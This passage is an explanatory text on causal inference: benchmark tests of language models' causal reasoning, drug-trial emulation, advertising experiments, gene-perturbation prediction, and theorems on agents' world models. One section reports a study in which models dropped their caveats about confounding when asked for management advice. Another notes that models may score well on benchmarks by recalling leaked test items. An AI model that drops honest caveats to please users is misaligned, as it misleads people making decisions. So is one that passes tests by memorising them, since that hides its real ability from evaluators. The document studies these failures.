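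The correction requires either knowing which hidden factor guided the expert or having the expert available during training. In the second method, the model chooses an action, the expert then reveals what he would have done, and the episode continues from the model's action. The model learns to predict the expert without treating its own past choices as his. Fixed records don't allow this, because if the model opens door 2 where the recorded expert opened door 1, the record does not contain what would have happened next. Another episode that starts with door 2 can't supply the missing outcome, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that episode.

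Much of the text on the web has this structure. A doctor who has seen an X-ray writes that the wrist is broken, and a treatment plan follows. A language model that continues the notes without the X-ray may write the same sentence and then predict the rest of the notes from it. If the notes already describe the X-ray in detail, the problem mostly disappears, since the model has the information that guided the doctor. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in such cases and large when the text is ambiguous and the model can't look anything up. Similarly, a pricing program trained on a good manager's decisions needs the competitors' prices that the manager saw.

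### Replacing familiar names

Tests from 2026 show how well current language models perform each of the three tasks. Many use CLadder, a 2023 generator of yes-or-no questions. Each question describes a small causal diagram, gives some probabilities and asks about an association, an intervention or a counterfactual. In principle, the question contains everything needed to answer it, but a model might also answer from what it has read about the subject.

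In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) separated these possibilities by replacing the variables' names with X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and so on. One of their questions uses assignment to a drug as an instrument. Assignment raises the share of patients who take the drug from 18% to 59%, and the share with freckles goes from 30% to 29%. Dividing the change in freckles (−0.01) by the change in drug use (0.41) gives an effect of about −0.02, so taking the drug does not increase the chance of freckles. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, gave the right answer with 99.5% confidence. With placeholder names and the same numbers, it gave the wrong answer with 53% confidence. It had probably relied on the implausibility of a drug that causes freckles.

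Replacing the familiar words in questions about interventions lowered the average accuracy of five small open models from 61.8% to 54.2%, where guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy fell from 64.2% to 57.5% for nine larger open models, with 70 billion to about a trillion parameters. When the original questions already used invented words, replacing them made no difference on average to the small models' accuracy, as one would expect if the models had been relying on the familiar words.

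The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which makes calculation much harder. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points. Some of the altered questions were ungrammatical, with "drinking coffee" turned into "X<sub>2</sub> coffee". The study's two other benchmarks showed much larger drops, but they are weaker evidence because their questions rely on everyday knowledge, and replacing the nouns removes information needed for the answer. Yu and Zhou did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude.

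### High scores without the diagram

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder. To test whether these scores reflect causal reasoning, they generated 9,866 new questions and removed the background conditions and the description of the diagram, without which a formal calculation can't reach a unique answer. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

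The generator left patterns in its questions. A model can answer many questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no knowledge of causation, reached 87% after training on superficial features of the questions. Four open language models that initially scored between 52% and 64% all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples.

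Clarke and colleagues think the frontier models most likely learned these patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data, though nobody outside the companies can check this. Some models may also have noticed that the diagram was irrelevant to many questions, or guessed the diagram from the subject. In any of these cases, a high score on CLadder is poor evidence that a model uses the diagram it receives. Clarke and colleagues also report that models with high scores on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar questions.

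Models do better when the text states the cause. On *METER* (2026), which asks several kinds of question about the same passages, Gemini 3 Pro identified causes with 93.5% accuracy, close to the human average of 95.8%. Questions about interventions and counterfactuals were harder for the models. People scored 92.8% on interventions and 91.0% on counterfactuals, while Qwen3-Next-Thinking, an open reasoning model, scored 72.5% on counterfactuals even with worked examples in the prompt.

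### Withholding a conclusion when the evidence is weak

Sometimes the right answer is that the data can't settle the question. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested two Claude models, one GPT model and one Gemini model on six invented cases. In one, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. Each model received every case both as a request for an academic examination of the causal relationship and as a request for management advice.

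A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

| Model | Cautious, academic question | Cautious, request for advice | Recovered after a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 71.4% |

The last column gives the share of incautious responses that became cautious after Okumura asked the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". Nearly all the cautious advice came from one case, in which the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five cases, where the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, one of 200 responses was cautious.

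Both the academic question and the follow-up mention causal relationships, so they partly indicate what to look for. The experiment shows that these models can name the problems when asked about causation but usually don't when asked for a plan. It used only six cases, all about AI adoption, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses although it was one of the models tested. The author scored 50 responses without seeing Claude's scores, and his agreed with 90% of them. The drop is still too large to dismiss. A shop owner who asks for help presenting a price rise to his partners should ask separately whether the sales log supports it.

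### Finding an effect nobody has reported

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated greenhouses, hospital wards, data centres and other systems in which something has gone wrong. Each system has about 25 controls with realistic names, but the researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so a model can't recall their effects and general knowledge is an unreliable guide. The agent can run 15 experiments, each of which either records 400 units as they are or sets any combination of controls on a new batch. It then has to recommend a fix and explain the cause. Its answer passes if the fix achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement and the explanation is mostly right.

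In an evaluation of 54 cases, GPT-6 Astra passed 43%, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models each passed less than 4%. Results varied between runs, with GPT-6.1 Sol passing 43%, 22% and 31% of the same cases in three attempts.

The next table shows only how often the fix worked, as a percentage, for five of the nine types of system. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from a larger set of 540 cases.

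| Difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| The association in the records has the wrong sign | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Two independent causes each need a fix | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

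In the second row, an agent that trusts the records will turn the control the wrong way, as Charlie did with the price of toothpaste. The best models often avoided this mistake by experimenting. They could not have avoided it by recitation, so they have to some extent learned to find effects that nobody has reported.

Chen and colleagues also examined why investigations failed. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in nearly 90% of cases, but only about half of their investigations tried a fix that worked. The unsuccessful answers mostly lacked a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a relevant control on its own in only 59% of cases. Agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so most failures occurred because the agents never tried one.

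In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and Shen (2026) reached a similar conclusion with systems whose variables have no meaningful names. They attribute 94.5% of the agents' mistakes to experimental design and the rest to inference from the results.

An agent that can answer a precise causal question may still be unable to work out which question to ask. In a companion test by Chen and colleagues, each question names the effect of interest, so the agent only has to obtain and read the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of these questions correctly, yet it almost never repaired a failing system. GPT-6 Astra answered only 62% with the same agent design, although it was the best at repairs. A single score for causal reasoning would not show these differences.

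As a simple baseline, a short program that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tests them in that order found a working fix in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The program kept all its data, whereas the agents had to rely on their own notes and stored files. Access to the full history raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate from 41% to 56%. Unlike Charlie, the program checks each correlation with an experiment before it recommends anything. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also includes a baseline that draws causal diagrams at random, because even random diagrams get some arrows right.

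Real investigations may be easier than those in *ACED* because an agent can use what it has read. An agent that has read about retail, for example, would know to ask about competitors' prices before running any of its 15 experiments, an advantage *ACED* deliberately removes. But real investigations may also be harder, because *ACED*'s simulated greenhouses respond at once and contain no measurement errors, and a bad experiment there only uses up one of the 15 attempts.

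## Checking predicted effects against experiments

Testing a learned model on records hidden during training, the usual method, doesn't test its what-if predictions. In the shop's log without competitors' prices, a high price seems to raise the rate of good sales by 2 percentage points, when it actually lowers the rate by 30 points. A model that has learned this pattern will still do well on hidden days from the same log, because the same manager chose those prices for the same reasons.

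Charging each price on a hundred randomly chosen days would expose the error. The measured difference would usually fall within 13 points of −30, which rules out +2.

### What counts as a test

The most direct test is to keep some interventions out of training and compare their measured effects with the model's predictions. If the model will be used to predict the effect of an action nobody has tried, every record of the held-out interventions has to stay out of training, not just a random share. Comparing the predictions with a trial that someone else ran on the same question works equally well.

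A natural experiment is an event that changes the action for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a printing error might put the high price on the shop's shelves for two weeks. The owner would have to argue that the error had nothing to do with demand or competitors' prices, whereas choosing the price by coin toss would guarantee this.

An analyst can check other consequences of the assumptions without intervening. One check is a negative control, such as the effect of today's price on yesterday's sales. Another is to estimate the same effect in two ways. If the log contains both the competitors' prices and the manager's orders, the back-door and front-door formulas should both give −30 points for the shelf price. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is false, but both estimates could be wrong even if they agree.

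### How to make the comparison fair

The analyst should write down the prediction, and how large an error would count as a failure, before seeing the experiment's result. An analyst who already knows the result may find good reasons to prefer an analysis that comes close to it. If there are ten reasonable ways to analyse a log, and each has an independent 20% chance of landing near the experimental result by luck, the chance that at least one does is 89%.

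The prediction and the experiment must also cover the same people and the same outcome. If only 77% of a group sees an advertisement, its average effect on the whole group is 77% of its average effect on those who see it. If the model predicts one of these effects and the experiment measures the other, the difference would look like an error in the model.

Comparing the model with a simple baseline shows whether the model adds anything. The baseline might predict that the action changes nothing, or that a new action has the average effect of earlier ones.

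Finally, the score should measure error in the effect. Suppose 100,000 people see an advertisement and 1,050 of them buy the product, of whom 1,000 would have bought it anyway. A model that estimates 847 purchases without the advertisement is only 15% too low, but its estimate of the advertisement's effect is 203 purchases, when the true effect is 50.

### Copying drug trials with insurance records

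RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, followed most of this procedure. It selected 32 drug trials, two of which were still running, and tried to reproduce their results using three American insurance databases. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the outcome.

For each trial, the team translated the rules on eligibility, treatment and outcome into criteria it could apply to insurance records. It registered the plan publicly before comparing outcomes. It then matched patients who started one drug with patients who started the other but had been about equally likely to receive the first, based on more than 100 characteristics recorded before treatment.

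Most results are hazard ratios, which divide the rate of events such as heart attacks on one drug by the rate on the other. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87. A raw comparison in the databases gave 0.57, which made the drug look far more protective than it did in the trial. Matching brought the figure to 0.82.

The team also classified the trials by how closely the records allowed it to copy their design.

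| | All 32 trials | 16 close copies | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between database and trial estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Many of the poor copies estimated a different effect from the one the trial measured. In five trials of asthma and chronic lung disease, participants had to stop their regular medication when they joined, which can cause a short-term rise in the events the trial counted. Ordinary patients don't change treatment this way. In one of these trials, IMPACT, the hazard ratio was 0.85, while the database gave 1.13, so the estimated effects were in opposite directions. In three other trials, treatment started in hospital. Insurance claims don't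 record drugs given there, so the database versions could follow only patients who had survived to go home.

Confounding probably contributed too. Nobody takes a placebo in ordinary care, so the team had to use patients on another drug instead. For three diabetes trials, that other drug was much cheaper, and the team expected the two groups of patients to differ in wealth, which the records don't show. In one of these trials, SAVOR-TIMI, the hazard ratio was 1.00, while the database gave 0.81.

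The contrast between close and poor copies is plausible, but the team devised the classification afterwards, when it could have known which pairs disagreed. The overall correlation also ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 depending on which one or two unusual trials were removed. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* supports the same explanation, but it is an exploratory analysis of the same trials. Even close copies sometimes disagreed with the original trial. The team closely copied ONTARGET, a trial of blood-pressure drugs that found 1.01, but the database gave 0.68 before matching and 0.83 after it, as one would expect if matching had removed only part of the confounding.

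The team predicted hazard ratios for the two trials still running before anyone had published their results. It predicted 0.91 for CAROLINA, where the result was 0.98, and 1.35 for PRONOUNCE, where the result was 1.28. The PRONOUNCE match is weak evidence because that trial's 95% interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, and almost any sensible prediction would have fallen inside it.

The project also shows that passing control checks does little to guarantee that a study will match its trial. The team examined 35 control outcomes, for which it already knew roughly what to expect, and 83% came out as expected. But six database studies differed from their trials by more than chance would explain, and five of those had passed their control checks.

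### Facebook's advertising experiments

Advertisers often have far more data than medical researchers, and they have no placebo problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 large Facebook experiments to test whether these advantages are enough to estimate an advertisement's effect from observational data. In each experiment, Facebook had randomly divided the target audience into people who could see the advertisement and a control group who could not. Comparing the two groups gave the true effect, apart from sampling error.

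The researchers then ignored the control group and tried to recover the effect by comparing people in the first group who had seen the advertisement with those who had not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do. These people also differ in other ways that affect how much they buy. Frequent visitors to Facebook see more advertisements and are also more active elsewhere online, so they buy more. Facebook's auction also favours showing an advertisement to people who seem likely to respond to it.

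To adjust for this, the researchers had more than 5,000 characteristics of each user, including Facebook's own estimates of how likely the user was to respond. They tried two methods. One used a neural network to estimate each person's probability of seeing the advertisement, then compared people with similar probabilities. The other, double machine learning, added a second network to predict who would buy, and combined the two predictions to limit the effect of errors in either.

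The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the rate of each outcome among those who saw it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In about three quarters of 1,673 comparisons, the estimate from double machine learning differed significantly from the experimental result. Both adjustment methods were more accurate than the unadjusted comparison about four times out of five, but the remaining error was often larger than the effect.

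Gordon and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between how accurately the networks predicted purchases and how accurately they estimated the effect. This is direct evidence from real data that fitting outcomes better doesn't necessarily improve what-if predictions.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook's auction is a program, so a log of its inputs or probabilities could be enough, as with the shop's pricing program, but platforms typically don't keep the details of billions of daily auctions. They mention a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that had records of individual bids and recovered the result of an experiment. The result supports their explanation, but it is a single case, on a system he had built himself.

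Past experiments can also be used to train a model that predicts the effects of new campaigns. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) trained a random forest on the measured effects of 2,226 Meta advertising experiments. For experiments outside its training data, the model explained 88% of the variance in extra conversions per dollar. The inputs can include figures that would be misleading as estimates of the effect, as long as their errors are consistent. For example, a raw comparison that is always about four times too high would predict the effect very well once the model had learned to divide by four. The method depends on the new campaign resembling the old ones.

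### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

In biology, researchers can often choose the actions themselves. They use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn a gene's activity up or down in many cells, which is called a perturbation, and then measure the activity of thousands of other genes. Testing every gene and combination would be too expensive, so researchers want models to predict the effects of untested perturbations. Confounding is a minor concern here, but overlap fails completely for any gene that nobody has perturbed.

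Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models, five of which had first trained on large collections of cell data. One test used 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The main baseline simply added the two separate effects:

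activity after both = activity after A + activity after B − activity without either

The baseline adds the separate effects of A and B, using no data on pairs. If a gene's activity is normally 5 but rises to 7 after A and to 6 after B, the baseline predicts 8 after both. All the deep models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

Biologists are most interested in cases where the effect of changing two genes together differs from the sum of their separate effects, so the researchers also looked for those. They identified 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene. None of the models detected them better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

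For single genes absent from training, none of the models consistently beat either a linear model or the average of the training perturbations. The best method was a linear model that described each perturbation using data from the same perturbation in a different type of cell. Pretraining on observational data on cells gave little benefit, while pretraining on data from interventions improved the predictions. The benchmark covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found a simple baseline that beat the best deep models.

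Weak baselines had hidden the problem. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, the paper that introduced one of the seven models, compared the model's single-gene predictions with a baseline that predicts no change, an earlier deep model and a method based on an inferred gene network. It did not compare them with the average of the training perturbations, which is easy to compute.

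*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* disputes the negative results and attributes them largely to the choice of metric. The objection has some force, because if a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes, a prediction of no change is right about the other 980, and a score averaged over all the genes will hardly penalise it. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that this dilution also pushes models towards predicting the average during training. It proposes placing each score on a scale from a negative baseline, which has no information about the perturbation, up to a positive one. One natural choice for the positive baseline is a repeat of the experiment, which *OCCAM* (2026) approximates by splitting the cells from each perturbation into two halves.

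But metrics can also overstate how well a model predicts. Cells in which any gene has been disturbed tend to differ from untouched cells in some of the same ways, so a model can score well by learning this shared response. In *Systema* (2025), simple averages performed about as well as three established models on ten datasets. As *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) points out, a model that beats the average has therefore learned something about particular perturbations, while a model that beats only a prediction of "no change" may not have.

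*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. The table shows six of the methods, scored on the genes that responded most strongly.

| Method | Correlation with measured effects | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest using known gene functions | 0.548 | 0.127 |
| Random forest using a pretrained model's description of genes | 0.519 | 0.118 |
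| Average of training perturbations | 0.489 | 0.124 |
| Linear model of the kind in the 2025 study | 0.477 | 0.143 |
| GEARS | 0.452 | 0.165 |
| Large Perturbation Model, a neural network | 0.267 | 0.251 |

The random forest results suggest that knowledge about genes helps predict the effects of untried perturbations, and that using it doesn't require a complicated network. The linear model did worse than the results of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues would suggest. However, the method with the highest correlation had a slightly larger squared error than the plain average.

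Panagopoulos and colleagues also found a fault in a common scoring procedure. Many models produce one prediction per perturbation, and the scoring software copies it once for every cell in the experiment before running a statistical test. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6 without adding information. As a result, significant changes appeared in 69% of cases even for a baseline that used no information about the perturbation. On the metric most exposed to this fault, the top-ranked method changed in 87% of comparisons when the researchers scored 4,000 genes (or all available genes, if there were fewer) instead of 50.

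A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" on the pretrained models and recommends choosing metrics to suit the application. A laboratory choosing ten genes for its next experiment should compare how many of a model's ten suggestions work with how many of a simple baseline's do.

### Why the three fields got different results

The results make more sense in light of what each field knew about how its actions had been chosen.

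| | Drugs | Advertisements | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chose the action | Doctors and patients | Users' habits and an auction program | Researchers |
| Missing information about the choice | Wealth and some details of illness | Most details of the auctions | Little |
| Did the data include the action in question? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main difficulty | Copying the trial's question | Hidden confounding | Predicting untried actions |

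The number of recorded characteristics was a poor predictor of success. The medical team used just over 100, and the advertising researchers used more than 5,000. Many of the drug studies compared two treatments for the same condition, so patients in both groups had a similar reason to see a doctor. People who do and don't see an advertisement may have much less in common.

The comparison between the fields isn't entirely fair. The RCT-DUPLICATE team chose trials that looked possible to copy, with the important confounders on record, whereas Gordon and colleagues randomly selected large experiments. A random selection of drug trials would probably have produced worse agreement than RCT-DUPLICATE found. Advertising effects are also small, so the same amount of leftover confounding causes a larger relative error.

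### What agreement supports

When a prediction agrees with an experiment, the assumptions behind it were good enough for that question. They may still be false, since two errors can cancel out. They may also fail for predictions about another action, even with the same data and method. The shop's log might contain everything the manager considered when pricing toothpaste but omit the supplier discounts he used to price dental floss. A successful test on toothpaste would then be only weak evidence that the predictions for floss are accurate.

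Published comparisons are also an unrepresentative sample. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review from 2026, found 106 pairs of database studies and trials, 93% of them about drugs and 41% in cardiology. Of the 541 reports excluded at full-text review, 446 had emulated a hypothetical trial, so there was no trial result to compare them with. People most need what-if predictions where nobody has run a trial, which is also where nobody can measure the error. Researchers may also be more willing to publish a study that agrees with a famous trial than one that disagrees. RCT-DUPLICATE avoided this publication bias by registering all 32 plans and reporting all 32 results.

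### How many interventions to test

An average error can be close to zero while individual errors are large. In RCT-DUPLICATE, the average difference between the logarithms of the trial and database hazard ratios was only 0.01, but the 95% range for a single trial-database pair ran from −0.38 to 0.39. If a similar database study gives a hazard ratio of 0.80, a trial of the same question could plausibly give one anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.18. Part of this range comes from chance variation in both studies. Testing more pairs would determine the average more precisely but would hardly narrow the range for a single pair.

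If the next intervention is like a random draw from the same pool as the n already tested, the chance that the model's prediction error for it will exceed the largest error so far is at most 1/(n + 1). This bound is 20% after four tests, 5% after 19 and 1% after 99. If 30 tests all succeed, the failure rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

These calculations must use the number of interventions, not the number of data rows. In their test of gene pairs, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues evaluated 310,000 predictions from each model, but these covered only 124 pairs. Measuring another thousand genes after the same perturbations would reveal more about those perturbations but little about how well a model predicts the effects of new ones.

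The rule also depends on the next intervention coming from the same pool as the tested ones. If the shop owner has tested 99 price changes of up to 10%, he has good evidence about another change of 8%, but he hasn't tested what would happen if he doubled the price.

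## Carrying a prediction into new and open-ended conditions

The owner tested 99 price changes, all in one town with the same competitors and customers. If he opens a second shop elsewhere, or shopping habits in his town change, his next price change won't come from the pool he tested. How much of his evidence still applies depends on what has changed.

| Change | Example at the shop | What he can still use |
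|---|---|---|
| The mix of circumstances shifts | Competitors are cheap more often | The old success rates, with new weights |
| A mechanism changes | Customers start comparing prices online | The parts of the model that don't involve customers |
| A new variable or actor appears | A discount chain opens across the road | Whatever the chain doesn't affect |
| People respond to the model's use | Competitors undercut the shop whenever its pricing program raises a price | The old figures, until competitors notice the program |

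### Moving an effect to a second town

Pearl and Bareinboim developed a method called transport for carrying an effect from one setting to another. The analyst draws the causal diagram as before, then marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. The analyst assumes that each unmarked variable responds to its causes in the same way in both. The analyst then checks whether the effects from the first setting, together with observations from the new one, are enough to compute the effect in the new setting.

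Suppose competitors' prices in the second town are high only 20% of the time, compared with 50% in the first. The analyst marks competitors' prices but not sales, which assumes that customers in both towns respond alike to the same prices. With an asterisk for the second town, the formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

At a high price, the chance of good sales is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30. At a low price, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. Raising the price lowers the chance of good sales by 36 percentage points in the second town, compared with 30 in the first. The owner only needs to count how often competitors' prices are high in the second town, and doesn't need sales records from there.

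The formula follows from the first rule of do-calculus if we treat the marker as another variable. If nothing hidden affects both competitors' prices and sales, no open path connects the marker to sales once we set the shop's price and hold competitors' prices fixed. We can therefore drop the marker from the expression for sales and use the old success rates.

If the towns differ only in how their managers choose prices, the effect needs no correction. For example, if a manager elsewhere faces the original mix of competitors' prices but sets his own by coin toss, his records will show the adjusted rates of 45% and 75%, not the first shop's raw rates.

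Reweighting by the wrong column can make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose the log records leaflets instead of competitors' prices. Competitors hand out leaflets on exactly the days when their prices are low, and customers ignore the leaflets. A third town has the original mix of prices but bans leaflets. An analyst who reweights for the absence of leaflets will assume that competitors charge high prices every day, and predict good sales 70% of the time at a high price. The correct figure is still 45%, because the ban affected only the leaflets. On the diagram, the marker would point to the leaflets, which have no influence on sales, so the analyst could see that the old effect carries over unchanged.

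Even a perfect experiment may lack the detail needed to predict results in new conditions. If the owner had randomised prices in the first town without recording competitors' prices, he would know the average success rates, 0.45 at the high price and 0.75 at the low price, but not the four rates behind them. The 0.45 could be the average of 0.9 with expensive competitors and 0 with cheap ones, or the reverse. In the second town, the probability of good sales could therefore be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.72 at the high price and from 0.60 to 0.90 at the low price. Raising the price could change that probability by anywhere from −72 to +12 percentage points.

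Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, derive bounds of this kind for systems with many possible actions. With these bounds, an agent can discard any action whose best possible result is worse than another action's worst, before running any experiments in the new setting. The owner couldn't discard either price, because the two ranges overlap between 0.60 and 0.72.

### When customers respond differently

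Now suppose customers in the first town start checking prices on their phones, and the share of high-price days with good sales falls to 10%, whatever local competitors charge. The marker now belongs on sales. Reweighting can only produce averages of the old rates, 0.7 and 0.2, so it cannot give a rate as low as 0.1. More records from before the change would only make the estimates of the old rates more precise.

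The owner could charge the high price on randomly chosen days and count the results. Or he could make an assumption about the new mechanism, such as that customers treat an online shop as another local competitor that is always cheap. The old rates for cheap competitors would then apply every day, giving 0.2 at a high price and 0.6 at a low one. This makes the old data usable by treating the changed mechanism as a changed mix. But the old data can't test the assumption, which in this example predicts twice the true rate at a high price.

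Physicists can often make better predictions because they know which part of a mechanism will change. Someone with the equation for the hanging lamp can predict its swing on the Moon by substituting the Moon's gravity, but there is no comparable equation for customers' behavior.

The discount chain poses a further problem because a marker can only go on a variable already in the diagram. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) likewise notes that a change in the set of variables is not naturally represented as an intervention. In hindsight, the analyst could add the chain as a variable that was "absent" on every day in the log. That describes the problem correctly, but overlap fails completely because the log contains no day with the chain present.

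If developers can list the possible changes, a program can work out which one has happened. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats each change as an intervention on a causal model. The planner keeps a probability for each change and updates it as it acts. Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that online shopping has or hasn't reached his town. He charges a high price on a day when competitors are expensive, and sales are bad. This result has a probability of 0.9 if online shopping has arrived and 0.3 if it hasn't, so the odds that it has arrived rise from even to 3 to 1. A second such day raises them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

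But if the real cause is roadworks outside the shop, the program will still assign a 90% probability to online shopping after the same two days. In an open-world setting, where nobody can list every possible situation, actor and action in advance, a high probability means only that one explanation fits better than the others on the list.

### Agents that perform well under many changes

A system that handles many different changes might seem to have learned the mechanisms themselves, which would be a reason to trust it under new changes. Two theorems make part of this idea precise.

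Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision and receives a score. They assume that the decision can't affect the environment and that the best choice depends on the environment's probabilities. Someone alters the environment and tells the agent how. The alteration might fix a variable at a constant value, shift its value, or be picked at random from several such changes with stated probabilities. For almost all problems of this kind, the best decisions under every possible alteration determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the score. The exceptions have measure zero, as in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

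The two lamps in the window illustrate how the proof works. The agent has to guess whether the second lamp is on, knowing that a visitor will turn on the first lamp with probability q and otherwise turn off the second. If the first lamp powers the second, the second is on with probability q, so the best guess changes from "off" to "on" when q passes 0.5. If both lamps instead depend on a hidden switch that is on half the time, turning on the first doesn't affect the second. The second is then on with probability 0.5q, so "off" is the better guess for every q below 1. An agent that always makes the best guess must behave differently in the two cases, so an observer could work out the wiring from its guesses.

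If the agent's decisions are only close to the best, they determine an approximate causal model, which may miss weak causal links. When the agent falls only slightly short of the best decisions, the model's error grows in proportion to that shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions under such changes.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The probability P that an action in one state leads to another never changes. A goal consists of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent's success rate on every goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible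 rate, its choices determine each P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

One can extract the probabilities by asking the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a door on 70% of pulls, and the agent must commit to opening the door either at most k times in 100 pulls or more than k times. As k increases, a good agent will switch from "more than k" to "at most k" near k = 70, and this switching point gives the probability.

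The next table applies the formula to an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate.

| Sub-goals, n | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

An agent that handles 101 sub-goals could misjudge the probability of a 1% event by 1.5 percentage points, so the guarantee allows it to treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such agents need not learn about rare transitions. They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model of this kind.

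Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals. Nayebi finds that the effects of actions can then be inferred from an agent's choices, but counterfactuals generally cannot, as we would expect from the example of the two drugs.

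### Why the theorems don't certify a real system

The theorems apply to an agent that performs nearly as well as possible across a family of changes or goals, and a benchmark score doesn't establish that. A pricing program that has done well in 20 towns has been tried under only 20 combinations of circumstances. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires good decisions under every mixture of changes to every variable that matters, including variables the program doesn't observe.

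Weaker evidence can sometimes be enough. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals but did well on most, so the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. However, they could measure that error because they had a complete list of the states and knew the correct probabilities, and nobody has such a list for a town's shoppers.

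An agent may also fail to acquire a causal model that it needs to succeed. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a model that its training data don't identify. A program trained only on the shop's log, without competitors' prices, couldn't learn the effect of price, even if learning it would improve the program's performance. According to the theorem, the program must then perform badly under some changes.

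Success in one environment is also weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success across several. Richens and colleagues show that an agent could achieve every goal in its environment without learning which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. In the shop example, the agent might not learn whether competitors copy the shop's prices or the shop copies theirs. Both cases could produce the same sequence of days, but a new tax on the competitors would affect them differently.

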